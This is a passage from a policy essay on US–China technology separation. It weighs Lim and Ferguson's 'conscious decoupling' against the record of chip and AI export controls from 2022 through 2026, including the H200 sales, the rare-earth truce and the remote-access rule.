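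Gupta would rather use American strength in chips to bargain. He notes that firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make up 90 percent of the chip equipment industry, and wants Washington to demand market-based industrial policies and equal treatment of foreign firms in return for access. His proposal fits the old hope of liberalising China better than anything in Sullivan's speech. But it relies on the dependence that Beijing wants to end, so a Chinese leader could find it about as alarming as a ban.

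### Would separation calm both sides?

Lim and Ferguson differ from all of these rivals in expecting separation itself to relieve some of the pressure over the medium to long term if neither government tries to reassure the other. Chinese firms with their own supply chains would no longer be vulnerable to American export controls, and companies shut out of each other's markets could do less harm there on behalf of their governments. This claim covers two of the at least four fears involved in the technology security dilemma. Lim and Ferguson don't test it against each fear, so doing that here means inferring from their argument.

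Complete separation does ease the fear of being cut off. That fear applies to the United States as well, because China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, according to The Straits Times. But the fear also encourages restraint. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that China's controls on rare earths "spooked" Washington into seeking a technological détente. Two self-sufficient countries would have less to fear from each other's export controls, and so less reason to hold back.

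Lim and Ferguson are probably right that keeping Huawei out of a network removes the risk that Beijing will misuse Huawei's access to it, including for spying. But this protects against less than it may appear to. Sullivan notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have planted malware on American networks, and they can do that even when no Chinese company supplied the equipment. Chinese and American companies would also still compete for customers in other countries.

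If the United States stops selling chips to China, its officials no longer have to worry that American chips are helping to design Chinese weapons. But if China then builds good chips of its own, its military will have them anyway, and Washington can no longer gain leverage by refusing export licences or threatening to.

Separation can do the most damage to America's technological lead, because it gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and costs American ones customers. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that lost sales in China leave American firms with less money to develop the next generation of technology. If American security depends on staying ahead, a successful Chinese chip industry is a threat however few American products it uses.

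How well conscious decoupling works depends on the product. It works best with 5G equipment, because the main worries there are spying and sabotage, and both countries can feel safer if each keeps the other's equipment out. Lim and Ferguson suggested starting with 5G.

AI chips are much harder because they raise all the other fears at once. Selling them leaves China dependent and may strengthen its military. The Trump administration hoped to keep China dependent on American AI technology, but Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that this conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Withholding the chips gives China a strong reason to build its own. If it succeeds, Beijing can worry less about supply, but Washington loses its influence over how China uses the chips. An agreement that reassured both governments would probably have to limit what each one builds or does with advanced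 computing, which would make it closer to the arms treaties of the 1970s than to the limits on trade that Lim and Ferguson describe.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

1. How much have controls accelerated China's efforts to make its own chips? Sullivan stresses that the efforts came first. Rhodium Group says that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" them.
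2. How long can the American lead last? The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that even on generous assumptions Huawei's output of AI computing power will fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. A commentary in Fortune (2025) says that the controls have "barely slowed China down".
3. How much military advantage does a lead in AI bring? Bateman suspects that people overestimate it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, disagrees with him in the foreword to Bateman's own report.
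4. Can Washington keep controls narrow once it has them? According to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, the small yard has in effect widened to take in whole supply chains.
5. Would Beijing slow down if Washington announced a limit and kept to it? Conscious decoupling and Bateman's strategy both need the answer to be at least partly yes. For Sullivan it matters less, since he would want the lead either way.

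## What chip and AI export controls since 2022 show

In October 2022, three years after Lim and Ferguson finished their chapter, the Biden administration imposed much broader controls, restricting exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. Lim discussed the decision the next month on his podcast, Australia in the World. The notes for the episode, *20th Party Congress; export controls; Australia-Japan* (2022), describe the decision as arguably the most significant in US–China relations for decades, and link to the "Conscious decoupling" chapter. They add that Beijing will see the controls as economic "containment" because the same technologies are common in commercial products. Lim also weighed the costs and benefits, but the notes don't include his conclusion.

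### Attrition

In slides for an April 2024 talk in Malaysia, *Geoeconomics and the strategic equilibrium in the Indo-Pacific*, Lim (2024) classes the chip controls as attrition, which he defines as disrupting economic activity to degrade an adversary's battlefield capability. He distinguishes this from coercion, which aims to change the target's behaviour. One of his examples of coercion is China's ban on Australian beef and lobster during a dispute over a Covid inquiry.

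This distinction makes a negotiated limit harder to imagine, though Lim doesn't draw that conclusion in the slides. A government under coercion can end the pressure by giving in, but one under attrition has nothing obvious to concede, because the restricting government wants it to stay weaker whatever it does. If Washington's policy is pure attrition, Beijing would gain little from behaving better and much more from making its own chips.

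Lim also explains why Washington restricts technology so far up the supply chain. During the Cold War, it applied export controls narrowly. It now believes it cannot separate the military uses of advanced chips from civilian ones, so it restricts the chips themselves and the machines that make them, regardless of the damage to legitimate business.

Lim lists several drawbacks of the controls. They affect companies outside the United States, such as ASML, and often civilian users. Western firms lose money, so they have a reason to get around the rules. Closing every gap is hard, and the target tries harder to diversify. Lim calls the debate between "control" and "run faster" central, meaning whether Washington should hold China back or focus on innovating faster.

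### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

- **October 2022:** Washington required licences for certain advanced chips bound for China. Lim picks out three features: new lists of controlled items, limits on what "US persons" may do, and control over foreign-made goods that contain American technology.
- **2023:** Washington extended the controls, and the Netherlands and Japan cooperated by restricting exports of lithography equipment.
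- **April and October 2025:** China tightened its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.
- **November 2025:** After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended its October controls. Washington suspended its new Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.
- **December 2025:** Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. A rule in January let officials consider applications case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
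- **November 2026:** Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.

The November rule closes a large gap in the older controls, which covered physical shipments. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent time on the same chip in Malaysia. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 750 H200s, which is small for an AI data centre. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

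The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned customers. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. The repeal removes a control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

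Dropping controls on model weights while tightening access to chips fits an argument Janet Egan made on Lim's podcast, in the episode *AI and policy, both foreign and domestic* (2026). Egan works on technology and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She argues that governments can regulate the physical things AI depends on (specialised chips, data centres and energy) more easily than data or algorithms, which are easy to transfer. The argument is Egan's, not Lim's, but it helps explain why so much of the conflict has focused on chips.

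### Beijing's response to the H200

The H200 decision comes closest to testing what happens when the United States relaxes a control. If China was building its own chips mainly because it couldn't buy American ones, allowing sales again should have slowed that effort, or at least led to large orders.

Little happened for months, and in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the senior US export control official, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, licensing imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

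By November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Reuters reported these figures in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing, not Washington, was keeping those chips out of mainland data centres. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

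Renewed access didn't restore China's willingness to depend on American chips, even though its companies needed more computing power. Lim and Ferguson's theory can explain this. They thought a promise alone would do little to reassure Beijing, and the H200 approval was weaker than a promise because officials could refuse any application and a later administration could end the sales altogether. A Chinese government that had learned from ZTE and Huawei would hesitate to build its AI industry on such uncertain access.

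However, an ambitious government would have done the same without the chip controls, and Made in China 2025 predates them by seven years. *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry*, a May 2026 commentary from the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, notes that China was reportedly mass-producing chips at the 7-nanometre level by 2023. That is too soon after October 2022 for those controls to have prompted most of the work, although the 2019 restrictions on Huawei may have contributed. Nobody can observe what China would have done without U.S. restrictions, so the evidence can't separate the effect of the controls from that of plans Beijing already had.

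The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers customers. A company that can buy from Nvidia has little commercial reason to choose a slower domestic chip, even if Beijing wants it to. The ban removed the Nvidia option, and in 2026 Beijing used import licences to stop it from fully returning. This is an inference about incentives, but it suggests that Washington helped Beijing shift demand to domestic chips.

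### The case that the controls backfired

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made this argument most persistently. In May 2025 he called the export controls "a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). He made a similar case to Congress in December 2026, shortly after resigning and returning to his post. According to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban leaves the market to rivals such as Huawei, which then improve and compete abroad. Nvidia has a lot of money at stake, as Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion.

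Huawei's survival gives the argument some support, since the company Washington tried to weaken in 2019 is now a leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Huang's remedy looks weaker, because American sales can create dependence only if Beijing allows the imports, and in 2026 it mostly didn't.

### The case that the controls work

Chris McGuire thinks the controls are working. He projected for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's output will fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. In his view, Huawei can't fill the gap Nvidia leaves because it can't make enough good chips.

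Huawei's output could grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output grew fivefold over those two years, Huawei could double its own and still drop from 5 percent to 2. If Washington mainly wants to stay ahead in AI, the share matters, and McGuire's projection is good news. But if it fears a military using the chips to simulate a weapon, which takes a fixed amount of computing, the absolute amount matters, and that could be rising.

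The quality gap is large too. According to the Institute of Geoeconomics, chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon still lag behind Nvidia's H200, which is no longer close to Nvidia's best. Nvidia's B300 reportedly has more than twice the performance of the H200, and Nvidia's Rubin generation could have 3.5 to 5 times the performance of the B300. Rubin could therefore have at least seven times the performance of the H200.

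Much of the apparent disagreement between McGuire and Huang is about two different controls. The ban on selling chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, while the ban on selling chipmaking equipment, including the Dutch and Japanese restrictions of 2023, limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. As long as Huawei can sell everything it produces, small changes in the number of Nvidia chips in China would have little effect on its business. Extra demand for Huawei's chips becomes dangerous to the American lead once China can make the equipment itself. In December 2025 there were reports that China had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which the Institute of Geoeconomics calls potentially significant if confirmed. Even with a working prototype, China would still be far from equipping a factory with reliable machines.

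### Smuggling, renting and China's models

Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies get computing power from legally imported chips, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed, which authorities suspect of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that Huang admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia hadn't known.

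Evasion counts against the controls, but it also suggests that they hurt Chinese buyers, since few people would take legal risks to get chips they could replace with Chinese ones. The November rule will make renting harder, but it is too recent to show any effect on China's AI developers.

The controls' effect on models is harder to measure than their effect on chips. Egan says the United States concentrates on scale, while China, short of advanced chips, emphasises open-source models and practical applications. Chinese developers now produce the best models that anyone can download and run, and these are some months behind the strongest American ones. That gap could mean that the controls hold China back, that China can come close to American performance with far fewer chips, or both. Since 2026, Beijing's own import limits have contributed to the chip shortage alongside the US controls.

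### Rare earths and the truce

Separation does not seem to have calmed the two governments. They eased some restrictions in late 2025, but mainly because each could still hurt the other.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the November 2025 arrangement as an exchange. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October rare-earth controls and agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. Washington approved the H200 a month later. The Institute of Geoeconomics links that approval to China's rare-earth controls, but Huang had also lobbied for it for months, and faster Nvidia chips had made the H200 less valuable. Rare earths were clearly part of why Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and probably part of why it approved the H200.

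In Lim's terms, China's rare-earth controls succeeded as coercion. He warns in his slides that coercion often fails because the demands are too politically damaging for the target government to accept, but Washington gave ground. US policy also became harder to classify. A government that wants only to degrade a rival's military capability has no reason to trade its controls for minerals or take a quarter of the proceeds from sales. Washington did both, which gave Beijing grounds to think that the controls were negotiable and that its rare-earth chokepoint was the way to bargain over them.

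Both governments have since extended the truce by only two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China's waivers for critical minerals run until the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

The truce may also have affected enforcement. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the restraint came from fear of the consequences rather than greater trust.

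The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the bureau itself. Congress was considering going further. The House had passed its own bill on remote access, and senators had proposed tracking AI chips and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

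Trump and Xi were friendly in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi said the two countries must "manage differences", but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions to test the détente.

Neither government is behaving as though it feels safer, though none of this measures how safe they feel. Lim and Ferguson could fairly reply that separation hasn't gone far enough to test their argument. They expected relief over the medium to long term, once each country had its own supply chains. In 2026 China still needs foreign chips and the United States still needs Chinese minerals. The two countries may be in the most uncomfortable part of the process, since each still depends on supplies that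 the other has shown it will restrict.

### What Washington asks of other countries

In their 2019 chapter, Lim and Ferguson imagined the European Union and Japan as referees who would monitor an agreement between Washington and Beijing. By 2025 Washington was asking other countries to take part in its restrictions. In *Security begins to reshape Asia Pacific economic cooperation*, Ferguson, Bohman and Lim (2025) report that in talks over Trump's April tariffs, American negotiators made the usual requests about market access but also wanted officials from the region to restrict outbound investment, reduce supply chain dependencies and align their export controls with those of the United States. The first deal, with Britain in May, included economic security provisions that many people read as aimed at China.

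Ferguson, Viking Bohman of Tufts University and Lim counted more than 250 arrangements between 2018 and 2025 in which governments agreed to cooperate on economic issues they linked to security. About half involved countries in Asia and Oceania. Supply chains were the most common subject, especially those for critical minerals, and fewer arrangements dealt with sanctions, export controls or foreign investment. Almost none contained binding rules, and most committed governments to little more than regular consultation.

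Lim and Ferguson see two loose, overlapping networks, one around the United States and one around China. Japan, South Korea and Australia are more deeply involved in the American network, while many countries in South, Southeast and Central Asia deal cautiously with both. Lim and Ferguson think some separation need not cause instability, because countries that diversify their suppliers are harder to coerce and may be more willing to stay open. They worry about "hard alignment and exclusive blocs".

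That is a more modest hope than a treaty between Washington and Beijing, and it doesn't need either government's consent. But it depends on other countries being able to trade with both, and the November 2026 rule makes that harder in AI. A data centre in Malaysia or Thailand now needs American permission to buy advanced chips, unless it qualifies for an exception, and its supplier needs a licence if the centre will do much work for Chinese companies.
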